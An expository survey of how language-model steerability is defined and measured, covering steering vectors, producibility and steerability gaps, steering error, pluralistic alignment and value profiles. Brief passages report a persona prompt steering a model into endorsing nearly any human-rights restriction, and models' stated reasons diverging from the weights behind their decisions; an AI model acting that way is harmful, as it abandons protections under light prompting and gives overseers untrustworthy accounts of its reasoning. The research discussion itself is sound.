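Changing the scale can reverse a comparison of steerability. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) measures shifts in log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of one choice divided by the chance of the other. In its worked example, a model favours the young over the old 60% of the time. A prompt in favour of the young raises this to 80%, a shift of $\ln(0.80/0.20) - \ln(0.60/0.40) \approx 0.98$, and a prompt in favour of the old lowers it to 55%, a shift of 0.20. On the Wasserstein index, the move from 60% to 80%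 is five times larger than a move from 95% to 99% (0.20 against 0.04), but in log-odds the move from 95% to 99% is larger (1.65 against 0.98). Which model counts as more steerable can therefore depend on whether the researcher thinks the last few percentage points are harder to gain.

The baseline has a similar effect in work with steering vectors. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) measured how much vectors strengthened 53 traits in two open-weight models. In one model, hyperbole gained 42 points on average and impoliteness 41, while respectfulness fell by 1.6. The paper treats traits like respectfulness as natural defaults, which the model already expresses strongly. So a user who wants a respectful model has no reason to avoid this one just because steering didn't make it more respectful.

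An average shift can also hide replies that moved the wrong way, so *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports two numbers. The first is the slope of the line that best fits the model's average behaviour as the steering strength increases. The second is the share of test items on which steering made the wanted answer less likely. That share could be a third even for a vector with a fairly high slope.

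The yes/no format raises another doubt, which Miehling and colleagues acknowledge. To check it, they asked Llama 3 8B an open question about whether it often starts arguments with people. The model replied that it tried to avoid conflict after one kindly principle, and that it loved stirring things up after one callous principle. With no principles, it said that it was a digital assistant and didn't argue with anyone. The steered replies fit the indices, but the unsteered one suggests that forcing a yes or no may produce a baseline the model wouldn't normally express.

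*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested whether vectors that worked on two-way choices also worked on free text, with mixed results. Steering moved the average sycophancy score in the intended directions, from 2.29 without steering to 1.35 with negative steering and 2.77 with positive steering. Negative steering lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it, to 2.51. Both directions raised the hallucination score by about the same amount. In 12 of 288 sets of replies, at least one reply never ended, a failure that a two-way choice can't reveal.

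A more basic limitation is that the index's only targets are the two ends of the scale. If someone wants a slightly more agreeable model, at 0.7, a model that reaches 0.95 still scores higher. The benchmark also scores each trait separately, because every test statement belongs to only one trait, so it can't detect whether a more agreeable model has become less conscientious.

### How close a person gets to an output the model can produce

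Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, start with a person who wants something. They represent what the person wants as a reward function $r$, which gives each possible output a value. This reward belongs to one person on one occasion, unlike the reward model in preference training. The model $m$ has a producible set $S_m$, containing everything it can output, and $h(m, r)$ is the output the person ends up with. The person's loss then has two parts:

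$$r^*_X - r(h(m, r)) = \underbrace{r^*_X - r^*_{S_m}}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m, r))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

The best conceivable output has reward $r^*_X$, and the best one the model can produce has reward $r^*_{S_m}$. If the best conceivable explanation of a pathology report has reward 10 for a patient, the best one the model can write has reward 8, and the one she gets has reward 5, then the producibility gap is 10 − 8 = 2 and the steerability gap is 8 − 5 = 3. A more capable model might close the producibility gap, but closing the steerability gap requires a better way for the patient to tell the model what she wants, or a model that responds better when she does.

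Researchers normally don't know a user's reward function, and they can't search everything a model might write for the best output. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by giving people a goal. They draw an output $x_g$ from the model, show it to a participant and ask the participant to get the same model to reproduce it. The reward is minus the distance from $x_g$, as other people judge it. Since the model has just produced $x_g$, the best available distance is zero and the producibility gap disappears. Whatever distance remains is the steerability gap:

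$$r^*_{S_m} - r(h(m, r)) = d\big(x_g,\, h(m, r)\big)$$

In the main study, 277 participants tried to match 554 goal images using ten text-to-image models, with five attempts at each image. Separate raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27% and "very satisfied" with 10%. The fifth attempt was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

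Raters judged that 54% of participants' first prompts described the goal image better than they described the image the model made from them. So in many cases the participant had described the goal reasonably well, but the model had not followed the description.

Much of the improvement over five attempts may have been luck. Vafa and colleagues gave GPT-4o only the participant's first prompt and had it write variations without seeing the goal or any of the images. Comparing best attempts, these variations achieved 52% of the participants' improvement with the same number of tries, and 87% with 20 tries.

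A steerability score depends on how people steer a model as well as on the model itself. In a further study with 500 participants, the researchers kept the image model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, the same and changed the steering method. After a first prompt, participants chose among variations of the image instead of rewriting the prompt. A small policy, trained by reinforcement learning on simulated users, set how much the variations differed. On ordinary images, the last image was better than the first 74% of the time, up from 55% with text prompts, and the average gain was about twice as large. On abstract tile patterns, which are hard to describe, the rate rose from 56% to 71%.

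The language-model study was smaller, with 62 participants, 118 goal headlines and five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and two versions of Gemini Flash. A model first rewrote a news headline in a particular style and tone. Participants saw both versions and had five attempts to make the same model turn the original into the rewritten one. Another 70 people supplied 2,030 ratings, which averaged 2.54 on a scale from 1 (very unsatisfied) to 4 (very satisfied). About 17% of the ratings were "very satisfied". The last headline was closer to the goal than the first in 47% of comparisons, no better than chance. The rate ranged from 40% for GPT-4o to 59% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but with standard errors of about six points, neither clearly differs from 50%.

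These results probably make language models look harder to steer than they are. Participants weren't allowed to use any word that appeared in the goal headline but not in the original, because otherwise they could have dictated the headline. But asking for a particular word is an ordinary way to steer a language model, as when a patient asks for an explanation that says "harmless". Participants also had to reproduce a particular headline, while someone with a real request may be happy with many different ones.

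Producibility is also harder to define for text than the formula suggests. A language model gives nearly every string of words some probability, however small, so its producible set, taken literally, contains almost everything. The producibility gap is then close to zero for every model, and the steerability gap has to account for every failure. To avoid this, a researcher would have to set a minimum probability for an output to count as producible. The benchmark avoids the problem by drawing goals from what the model readily writes, so it rarely tests unusual requests, which are often the ones people need most help with.

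Vafa and colleagues point out that the steerability gap has a loophole, too. A model that can produce only one output is perfectly steerable, because everyone gets the best output it has. They demonstrated a mild version of this by limiting how many random starting points (seeds) an image model could use. With fewer seeds, people reproduced the goal images more closely, but the model could no longer come as close to images from other sources. Vafa and colleagues therefore recommend measuring both gaps.

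### Distance from a requested point

People ask models to make a text longer and more formal far more often than shorter and more formal, so a benchmark built from real chats will contain few requests of the second kind. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, wanted to test common and rare requests equally. They place every text in a goal space, where each axis is a measurable attribute scaled from 0 to 1. A source text sits at $z_0$, the user wants it moved to $z^*$, and the model's rewrite lands at $\hat z$. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the last two:

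$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

The paper's measure of steerability is the average of this error over evenly spread sources and targets, so a lower number is better. To see what went wrong, Chang and colleagues split the error into a part along the requested direction and a part at right angles to it. With $u$ as an arrow of length 1 pointing from $z_0$ to $z^*$, and $e = z^* - \hat z$, they define

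$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or fell short of the requested change, as a share of that change. Orthogonality is how far the text moved perpendicular to the requested change, as a share of the total distance it moved.

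In a two-dimensional example, the first axis is reading difficulty and the second is formality. The source text is at (0.5, 0.5), and the user wants it harder to read but no more formal, at (0.8, 0.5). On the paper's scale, that is a change from about an eighth-grade to an eleventh-grade reading level. The model returns a text at (0.7, 0.8), so the error vector is (0.1, −0.3), with length 0.32. Along the requested direction, the text falls 0.1 short of a requested change of 0.3, so miscalibration is 0.33. The error perpendicular to that direction is 0.3 and the text moved 0.36 in total, so orthogonality is 0.83, meaning that most of the change was an increase in formality.

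The paper's test measures reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Formulas compute all four from the text, so no other model has to judge the result. The test used 64 source texts with 32 goals each, or 2,048 requests, and each request called for changes to three of the four attributes. The prompts used "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones, and in the main comparison they also included an instruction to change nothing else. The researchers sorted requested and actual changes into the same size bands, so that a model wouldn't lose points for failing to guess exactly what "slightly" meant.

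Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Miscalibration fell with model size, from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Orthogonality improved much less with size, and the best single-attempt median of any model was 0.718. Llama 3.3 70B also had more trouble with requests that go against the usual pattern. Its error was 0.404 when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move together, and 0.535 when the user wanted them to move in opposite directions.

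Chang and colleagues call the sideways movement a side effect, measured relative to the user's request. Yang and colleagues use the same term for losses relative to an unsteered model, such as lower fluency after adding a vector.

A model can produce this sideways error by carrying out only part of a request, even with no side effects in the everyday sense. Suppose the user asks for a text to become both harder and more formal, from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.8), and the model makes it harder but leaves formality alone, so the text lands at (0.8, 0.5). The model changed only what the user asked it to change, but orthogonality is 0.71 because the text moved at an angle to the requested direction. Every request in the main test involved three attributes, so a median near 0.7 could come largely from models doing some parts of the request and neglecting others.

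Requests that don't mention formality give clearer evidence. When Chang and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B to make texts harder to read and to change their vocabulary and length, the texts also tended to become more formal. This looks like a real side effect, although many readers would expect a harder text to be more formal and might not mind.

### Trying to reduce the error

Chang and colleagues tried several ways of prompting Llama 3.1 8B, including asking it to propose edits before rewriting and giving it specific tips, such as using fewer contractions. Adding tips and removing the instruction to change nothing else reduced median miscalibration the most, from 0.667 to 0.444. Orthogonality stayed high with every prompt they tried.

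Best-of-N sampling worked better. When the researchers drew four rewrites and kept the one with the lowest steering error, the 8-billion-parameter model reached 0.404 and beat a single attempt by any of the larger models, including GPT-4.1. Each further doubling of N lowered the median by at most 0.031. Choosing the best rewrite also requires the target's coordinates, which are easy to provide in an experiment but which a user who types "a bit simpler, please" hasn't supplied.

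They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama 3.1 8B to reduce the error. This experiment used only reading difficulty and formality, and each request changed one of them. The table shows averages over 1,024 requests about texts the model hadn't seen in training. These averages aren't comparable with the four-attribute medians above.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
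|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce the full steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full error cut that error by more than half and beat the best of 128 untrained attempts. Orthogonality, however, rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. (The paper's text gives 0.121 for the trained model, but its table lists that figure for best-of-128.) The untrained model returned the source text unchanged for 13% of requests, and training stopped this. The copies gave the untrained model an unfair advantage on orthogonality, because a copy has no sideways movement even though it ignores the request.

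The copying also complicates the paper's claim that training separated the two attributes. Before training, average orthogonality (lower is better) was 0.216 for requests to move difficulty and formality together and 0.330 for requests to move them in opposite directions. After training, the figures were 0.322 and 0.317. The difference almost vanished, as Chang and colleagues report, but mostly because the model got worse at moving the two together, which had been the easier request. If the untrained model often copied the text in response to those requests, its low score made it look better than it was, and training may have helped more than these figures suggest, though the averages alone aren't enough to tell.

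The scores also inherit the flaws of the formulas behind the axes. Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade:

$$0.39 \times \frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} + 11.8 \times \frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}} - 15.59$$

In one example from Chang and colleagues, the trained model made a news story less formal by adding words like "totally" and "super". Average sentence length rose from 23 to 33 words, and the school grade needed to read the story, as estimated by a formula, rose from 9.9 to 12.6. The model was penalized for this side effect, though few readers would find the new version nearly three grades harder. A language model asked to judge which of two versions was harder to read agreed with the formula 73% of the time. For length, agreement was 84%. Word counts and grades are easy to audit, but they don't measure most of what people ask for, including tone, emphasis and the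 quality of an explanation.

### How one model can earn opposite scores

A hypothetical model can explain a pathology report in only three styles: chatty, neutral and journal. The table gives each style's position on two axes, how technical the text is and how long it is.

| Style | Technical level | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| Neutral (the default) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Journal | 1.0 | 0.7 |

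A nurse has the neutral version and wants one that is more technical but not longer, at (0.8, 0.5). She asks for it and gets the journal version.

On technical level, the model has an index of 0.5 in each direction, the highest possible for a model that starts in the middle, so it is perfectly steerable by Miehling and colleagues' measure. If the nurse's reward is minus the distance from what she wants, the journal version is the best of the three, at a distance of 0.28, against 0.30 for the neutral one. She got the best text the model can produce, so her steerability gap is zero, also a perfect score, and the whole loss of 0.28 is a producibility gap.

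The model did badly by Chang and colleagues' measure. It changed the text a lot, but the steering error is 0.28, barely better than the 0.30 the nurse would have had by keeping the neutral version. Miscalibration is 0.67 because the text is far too technical, and orthogonality is 0.37 because the text is also too long.

Suppose a developer teaches the model a fourth style at exactly (0.8, 0.5), but the nurse's request still produces the journal version. The model can now produce what she wants, so the producibility gap falls to zero and the steerability gap rises from zero to 0.28. The model has become more capable and, by this definition, less steerable, although the steering error and the two indices stay the same.

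The opposite conflict is also possible. A model that always writes at (0.8, 0.5) gives the nurse exactly what she wants, with a steering error of zero. Its indices are also zero because no request changes its output, so a patient who wants plain language still gets the nurse's version.

These disagreements arise because the three definitions measure distance to different targets and compare the result with different things.

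| Definition | Target | What the result is compared with | Who steers in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from baseline | Either end of a trait scale | The unsteered model | Fixed statements in the system prompt |
| Steerability gap | An output drawn from the model | The best output the model can produce | A person with five attempts |
| Steering error | An evenly sampled point in goal space | The target itself | A prompt written from a template |

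For a user like the nurse, the steering error is the most relevant measure, provided the axes capture what she cares about. The two gaps are more useful to a developer, who needs to know whether to extend what the model can write or improve how it responds to requests. The shift from baseline measures whether a model can take on widely different outlooks at all. Miehling and colleagues built the benchmark to test this because they wanted models able to reflect many value systems.

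If reward is the negative of the distance from the target, the steering error is the sum of the producibility gap and the steerability gap, and best-of-N sampling can estimate how much each gap contributes. In the reinforcement-learning experiment, the untrained model's average error was 0.300 on one attempt and 0.210 for the best of 128 attempts. The model was evidently able to write the better versions, so its producibility gap was at most 0.210, which means that at least 0.090 of the error was a steerability gap. More samples might have shown a larger steerability gap.

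The newest models in the three studies are from spring 2025, so the error and satisfaction rates may well be out of date. Better models would not remove the conflicts between the definitions, because those follow from the formulas. A claim that one model is more steerable than another needs to state the target, the point of comparison, and who or what did the steering.

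## Steering defined as taking on a perspective

A model can hit a requested length and reading level exactly and still misrepresent the view that the user wanted it to express. Researchers who study pluralism, the problem of how one AI system can serve people whose values conflict, therefore define steering by the perspective an answer represents. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, wrote a definition that later papers have taken up. They start with a set $A$ of attributes, which can be values, schools of thought or the outlooks of whole groups. A model $\mathcal{M}$ is steerably pluralistic with respect to $A$ if, for a query $x$ and an attribute $a$ in $A$, it produces a response

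$$y = \mathcal{M}(x, a) \quad \text{that faithfully reflects } a$$

A response faithfully reflects $a$ if it is consistent with $a$ or follows from it. The user can convey $a$ by any method that works while the model is running, such as a prompt, examples or a steering vector. A model scores higher on the persona indices of Miehling and colleagues the further it moves along a trait scale, whereas this definition requires the answer to suit the perspective.

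### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of whether it is moral to choose not to get a vaccine, with three possible answers: moral, immoral, or dependent on context. Suppose that 60% of a town's residents say "immoral", 30% say "it depends" and 10% say "moral". The 2024 paper describes three ways a model can handle such a disagreement.

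| Kind of pluralism | Requirement | What the model does with the vaccine question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | $\mathcal{M}(x) = W(x)$, the set of all reasonable answers | Presents all three answers in one reply |
| Steerable | $\mathcal{M}(x, a)$ faithfully reflects $a$ | Answers "moral" for a believer in individual liberty and "immoral" for someone who puts the collective good first |
| Distributional | $\mathcal{M}$ gives each answer as often as a population $G$ does | Gives one answer at a time, and says "immoral" in about 60 conversations out of 100 |

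In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that people find acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues include an answer in the window if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. Whether 10% of a town is significant, for example, is a judgement call. If the window is too wide, fringe views appear to have the same standing as common ones, so Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model could also state how much support each answer has.

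Distributional pluralism suits someone who is piloting a survey and wants the model to give each answer as often as residents do. It doesn't help a resident who wants to understand how defenders of individual liberty think, because the model will answer that refusing a vaccine is immoral six times out of ten.

A model that could represent every resident faithfully would supply the other two kinds as well. Listing the residents' different answers gives the Overton reply (after removing any unreasonable ones), and averaging over their perspectives gives the distribution:

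$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_a P(a)\, P(y \mid x, a)$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of residents who hold perspective $a$. The reverse doesn't work, because the figures 60, 30 and 10 don't reveal which residents gave which answer.

Groups are awkward steering targets for the same reason. If $a$ is "residents of this town", it doesn't determine a single answer to the vaccine question. Sorensen and colleagues point out that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma while a population allows several, and that the two may need different measures of faithfulness.

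### What "faithful" can mean

An answer can be consistent with a perspective without following from it, so these are different standards. For example, someone who puts the collective good first could consistently say that refusing a vaccine is immoral, or that it depends on how contagious the disease is. As a perspective gets vaguer, more answers are consistent with it and fewer follow from it.

Agreement on the answer may not be enough either. Suppose a model speaking for individual liberty answers that refusing a vaccine is moral because vaccines are unsafe. The answer is the expected one, but the reason is medical, and a defender of liberty needn't accept it. An argument from liberty would also apply to a new question, such as whether adults should be free to ride a motorcycle without a helmet, but an argument about vaccine safety wouldn't. New questions are therefore a way to test a model's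 reasons without relying on its own account of them.

Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, a workshop paper, tried to estimate reasons from decisions alone. The perspective in their study belongs to an organisation. They describe each of its past cases by a list of cues, and use logistic regression to estimate how much weight each cue had in its decisions. They then have a language model decide the same cases, estimate its weights in the same way, and compare the two lists by their cosine similarity:

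$$\cos\theta = \frac{\beta_{\text{org}} \cdot \beta_{\text{LLM}}}{\lVert\beta_{\text{org}}\rVert\,\lVert\beta_{\text{LLM}}\rVert}$$

If a bank gives savings a weight of 3 and job tenure a weight of 1, a model with weights of 6 and 2 scores 1, because the proportions are the same. A model with weights of 1 and 3 scores 0.6, and one with weights of −1 and 3 scores 0. Weller and Barkett call this score process alignment.

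Their first study used 1,000 decisions of the European Court of Human Rights on the right to a fair trial, half of which found a violation. GPT-5.4-mini coded each case for 45 cues, such as delay or access to a lawyer. Among ten models, process alignment ranged from −0.211 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.844 for GPT-5.4-mini itself. Models that weighed the cues more like the court also agreed with its rulings more often (a correlation of 0.85 across models and prompts).

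The second study used a German dataset of consumer credit decisions. The table shows five models' results on 600 applicants, half rated good risks and half bad in the historical data.

| Model | Process alignment | Accuracy | Applicants rated good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.057 | 53.5% | 9.2% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 0.025 | 52.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.033 | 48.3% | 68.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.043 | 48.8% | 37.5% |
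| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.246 | 44.2% | 50.5% |

Weller and Barkett conclude that models with similar accuracy can have very different decision policies. The approval rates support this, and the cues predicted each model's decisions well, so the models weren't just guessing. But a model that rejected every applicant would also have scored 50%. The credit study shows models failing in different ways, which is less worrying than models succeeding for the wrong reasons. Showing that models do succeed for the wrong reasons would require a task on which they are accurate but weigh the cues differently from the organisation, and neither study provides one.

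Weller and Barkett also told the models which cues the organisation weighed heavily. In the court study, this raised GPT-5.4-nano's alignment by 0.906 and Claude Haiku's by 0.682. Eight of the ten models moved towards the court, but only three moved by a statistically significant amount. In the credit study, every model moved slightly towards the bank, but none rose above 0.21.

The credit models adopted only some of the bank's weights. The historical decisions gave applicants' foreign-worker status and their sex and marital status about as much weight as legitimate cues such as housing, so a model that copied them perfectly would also have discriminated. After the instruction, the models' average relative weight on the applicant's checking account rose from 0.18 to 0.35, while their weight on foreign-worker status fell in four models out of five. Part of that fall may be arithmetic, because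 more weight on one cue leaves relatively less for the others, but Claude Haiku's drop from 0.15 to 0.03 seems too large for that alone to explain. Weller and Barkett can't tell whether the models were refusing to discriminate or were unable to adopt an arbitrary policy.

Weller and Barkett also report that the models' stated reasons differed from the weights in their decisions. Claude labelled foreign-worker status as highly important in 56.8% of cases, but the five models' decisions gave it an average weight of 0.11, slightly below the bank's 0.13. Claude's own weight was 0.15 before the instruction, above the bank's, so its labels clearly conflict only with its decisions after the instruction.

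### Choosing the response nearest a profile

Most users, unlike an organisation with a long record of decisions, can't supply a target of this kind. In *Steerable Pluralism*, Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025) let the user describe the perspective in a profile that lists attributes and a desired level for each, from 0 to 1. The model then chooses among ready-made responses instead of writing its own. Their method, few-shot comparative regression, has three steps.

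First, the program finds five similar questions whose responses people have already rated on an attribute such as care, and puts them in the prompt as examples. Next, the language model reads the new question and all its possible responses together, and gives each response a one-sentence rationale and a score from 0 to 100 for that attribute. It repeats this for every attribute in the profile. Finally, ordinary code rescales the scores and picks the response $r$ whose scores $\hat{s}_j(r)$ are closest to the target levels $t_j$:

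$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_r \sqrt{\sum_j \big(\hat{s}_j(r) - t_j\big)^2}$$

One of their examples is the question of whether it is better to break up with a partner amicably or to burn all your bridges. In the sample output, the amicable response scores 83 for care and the other scores 0. For a user whose target for care is 1, the distances are 0.17 and 1, so the program picks the amicable response. For a target of 0.4, the distances are 0.43 and 0.40, so it recommends burning the bridges. That seems wrong, because a person who cares moderately about kindness probably gives it moderate weight against other considerations and isn't looking for a moderately unkind answer. Adams and colleagues mention weighted attributes as a possible extension.

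They tested the method on 336 moral questions rated for six values, including care, fairness and loyalty, and on 500 requests rated for five qualities of the answer, including correctness and verbosity. A choice counted as correct if people's ratings of the chosen response were closest to the target profile. With two responses to choose from, guessing gets 50% right. The table compares the method with simply describing the profile in the prompt.

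| Questions | Model | Profile in the prompt | Few-shot comparative regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| Moral | Llama 3.3 70B | 54.8% | 58.9% |
| Answer quality | Llama 3.2 3B | 52.0% | 59.0% |
| Answer quality | Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 68.4% |

The method did better in every row, but on moral questions it stayed within nine points of guessing, even with the larger model. Adding the rated examples raised its scores by 0.4 to 1.9 points. Letting code make the final choice also helped with profiles that specify low levels of everything. A prompted model struggled with these because it was trained to favour responses that people rate highly.

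Scoring is slow. For a full profile on the moral questions, the 3-billion-parameter model took 131 seconds per question, compared with 8 seconds for the prompted version. However, one set of scores can be reused for any number of users, since only the last step depends on the profile. The profiles came from a grid of possible values, and Adams and colleagues leave tests with real users to future work.

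### When more steerability is worse

A request to imitate a perspective can also work too well. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts a right. They asked eleven models for their views, and GPT-4.1 graded each reply from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it). Two people who graded 100 of the replies agreed exactly on 56% and within one point on 95%, so small differences in these scores mean little.

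Each model answered once with no system prompt, once as a staunch defender of individual rights, and once as a staunch defender of government authority and social control. Both personas put their cause "above all else". The steerability score is the difference between a model's highest and lowest average grades, so it can't exceed 4.

In English, the average gap was 3.10, larger than in Romanian or Chinese. Gemma 3 27B moved the most. Without a persona it averaged 2.27, the second-lowest endorsement of any model, but as a defender of government authority it came close to 5, endorsing almost every restriction. Claude Sonnet 4 moved the least and averaged only 2.4 under the same instruction. Unlike the models as a group, it was harder to steer in English than in the other two languages. Samway and colleagues suggest that its safety training in English may not carry over fully to other languages.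 They queried the models between June and October 2025, so the ranking probably doesn't hold for current models.

By the definition of steerable pluralism, Gemma did better than Claude here if the set $A$ includes "government authority above all else". A student arguing the government's side in a debate would agree, but a court using a model to help draft opinions would not want one sentence in the prompt to make it approve nearly any restriction. Sorensen and colleagues accept that some attributes should be off limits, though who decides which ones is a separate question.

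Gemma's answers may not have been faithful either. Endorsing nearly everything fits the wording of the prompt, but many real defenders of strong government would presumably object to torture or slavery, which the scenarios include. Sorensen and colleagues warn that broadly defined attributes can oversimplify the people they are supposed to represent.

### From a perspective to a person

A perspective helps with personalisation only if it predicts what the person would say. In the imaginary town, a model that knew the exact distribution of answers and guessed "immoral" for everyone would be wrong about 40% of residents. Two random residents would agree 46% of the time ($0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2$). A narrower label, such as "residents over 60", improves the guess only if people in that group answer differently from the town as a whole or agree with each other more.

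To find out how much such labels reveal, Sorensen and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B to predict people's ratings from different kinds of information about them, and tested it on people it hadn't seen. One version received demographic facts. Another received some of the person's own earlier ratings. A third received a value profile, a short text in which Gemini 1.5 Pro described the values that those ratings seemed to express. They measured the usefulness of a description $g$ by how much it reduced the average prediction loss:

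$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[-\log p(y \mid x, g)\big]$$

If the model gives a person's actual answer a 50% chance without the description and 60% with it, the gain is $0.69 - 0.51 = 0.18$.

Past ratings were the most informative. Value profiles kept more than 70% of that information on the four largest datasets, although one of these treats each written value as a rater, so only three involve real people. On two of those three, which cover hate speech and toxic chatbot conversations, demographic facts added little, even when the model received all of them. The exception was a survey of American political opinions, where party and ideology were highly predictive and demographics were more informative than value profiles. So a group label can be very informative about an individual when the questions divide the groups.

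The variation within groups is clear when people are sorted by how they rate. Sorensen and colleagues assigned each person to whichever of a few value profiles best predicted their ratings. For the political survey, the clusters largely matched the split between liberals and conservatives. For toxic conversations, two clusters captured 60% of the usable information and differed mainly in how easily people took offence. With four clusters for the same data, each cluster contained almost the same share of each demographic group, so people of the same age or from the same country were spread across all four.

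With the same number of clusters or fewer, this sorting also predicted ratings better than the best single demographic label. The comparison favours the clusters, because only they require some of a person's ratings in advance. A developer who knows only a new user's age and country can't assign that user to a cluster yet.

A model may not make good use of a person's own answers even when they are in the prompt. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) define in-context steerability as the ability to use information in the prompt to override what the model would otherwise predict. They compared pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions of the same models tuned to follow instructions. The tasks included predicting an individual's next answer from earlier ones. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and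 raised it in 7. On general tests of knowledge and ability, it lowered accuracy in only 2 of 24 comparisons.

Instruction tuning harmed the models mostly by making them overconfident. For individuals in the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, Gemma 3 12B picked the person's actual answer 42.1% of the time before instruction tuning and 40.4% after, but its average loss rose from 1.50 to 4.10. Assuming natural logarithms, the typical probability it gave to the person's actual answer fell from about 22% to under 2%. Instruction-tuned models were also worse at matching the spread of answers in a population in 20 of 21 comparisons. Preference training with a small $\beta$, which can turn a 62% majority into near certainty, would produce this kind of overconfidence, but Sorensen and colleagues do not settle on a cause.

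Their remedy, Spectrum Tuning, goes back to the pretrained model and trains it on sequences that contain a short description followed by many answers from one person or one random process. The model learns only from the answers. On multiple-choice tasks from sources outside the training data, the loss was lower than the pretrained model's in 14 of 15 comparisons. Accuracy improved in 3, fell in 2 and did not change significantly in the other 10. The method mainly improved how well the models' probabilities reflected the uncertainty about a person's answers. On the World Values Survey, the retrained Gemma picked the right answer only 42.6% of the time.

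## What steering should cover, and who may set the target

Ordinary ways of adjusting a chatbot count as steering under some definitions but not others. The table applies the four main definitions to six cases.

| Case | Changing activations | Light, deliberate control | Moving the output towards a requested target | Reflecting a chosen perspective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A business's system prompt | No, it changes the input | Yes, an input control | Yes, if the replies change as requested | Only if the prompt names a perspective |
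| Memories a chatbot stores about its user | No, they usually enter through the prompt | Yes, if building the memory feature is deliberate enough | Yes, if replies get closer to what the user wants | Only if they reveal the user's perspective and the reply fits it |
| Best-of-N selection | No, it chooses among finished outputs | Yes, an output control | Yes, if the score rewards the user's target | Only if the score measures fit with a perspective |
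| A steering vector | Yes | Yes, a state control | Only when the text changes as intended | Only if the vector stands for a perspective |
| An adapter trained on one person's choices | No, it changes weights | Yes, a structural control | Yes, if switching it on brings replies closer to what that person wants | Only if it captures the person's outlook and can be switched on for them |
| General safety training | No, it changes weights | Doubtful, since it is a structural control but hardly a light one | No, it sets the behaviour that users start from | No, it is the same whatever the user's perspective |

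Only the steering vector satisfies the narrow definition, and general safety training doesn't clearly satisfy any of them. For the methods in between, whether one counts as steering often depends on details its name doesn't specify. In best-of-N selection, for example, if a pooled reward model scores the candidates, the reply moves towards what the average rater likes, and a nurse who wanted something more technical may get no closer to it. If the score instead measures how far each candidate is from her request, the same procedure steers towards her target.

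Stored memories are hard to classify under the broad definition, which requires control to be deliberate. Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about chemotherapy, and a month later, because it remembers this, it explains her pathology report more gently than it otherwise would. The developer built the memory feature deliberately, but nobody asked for a gentle explanation.

The definitions differ on where the change happens, who makes it, what may change and how to tell whether it worked. Some of these differences are only about terminology, but others affect what researchers measure and what users may do.

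### Where the change is made

This disagreement is mostly about what the word "steering" means. A researcher who uses it only for changes to activations and one who also uses it for prompts can run the same experiment and get the same numbers, and neither will mislead anyone if they state exactly what they changed.

A policy on steering needs to list the control surfaces it covers, such as prompts and activations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the company gives each policy and instruction a level of authority, and that its models should follow the higher one when two conflict. A steering vector isn't an instruction, so a ranking of instructions won't necessarily restrain someone who can edit the activations directly. If anyone can download a model's weights, rules about prompts won't be enough. In the ethics statement of their toolkit paper, Miehling and colleagues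 acknowledge that better control also helps people who want a model to comply with harmful requests, and they write that people already exploit these mechanisms.

How researchers define steering can also affect how they try to fix a model's shortcomings. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) include adapting to dialects and low-resource languages under steerability. They point out that prompting may help little if the training data barely cover a community's language or culture. A team that limits steering to what happens during generation might keep looking for a better prompt or vector when the model needs better data.

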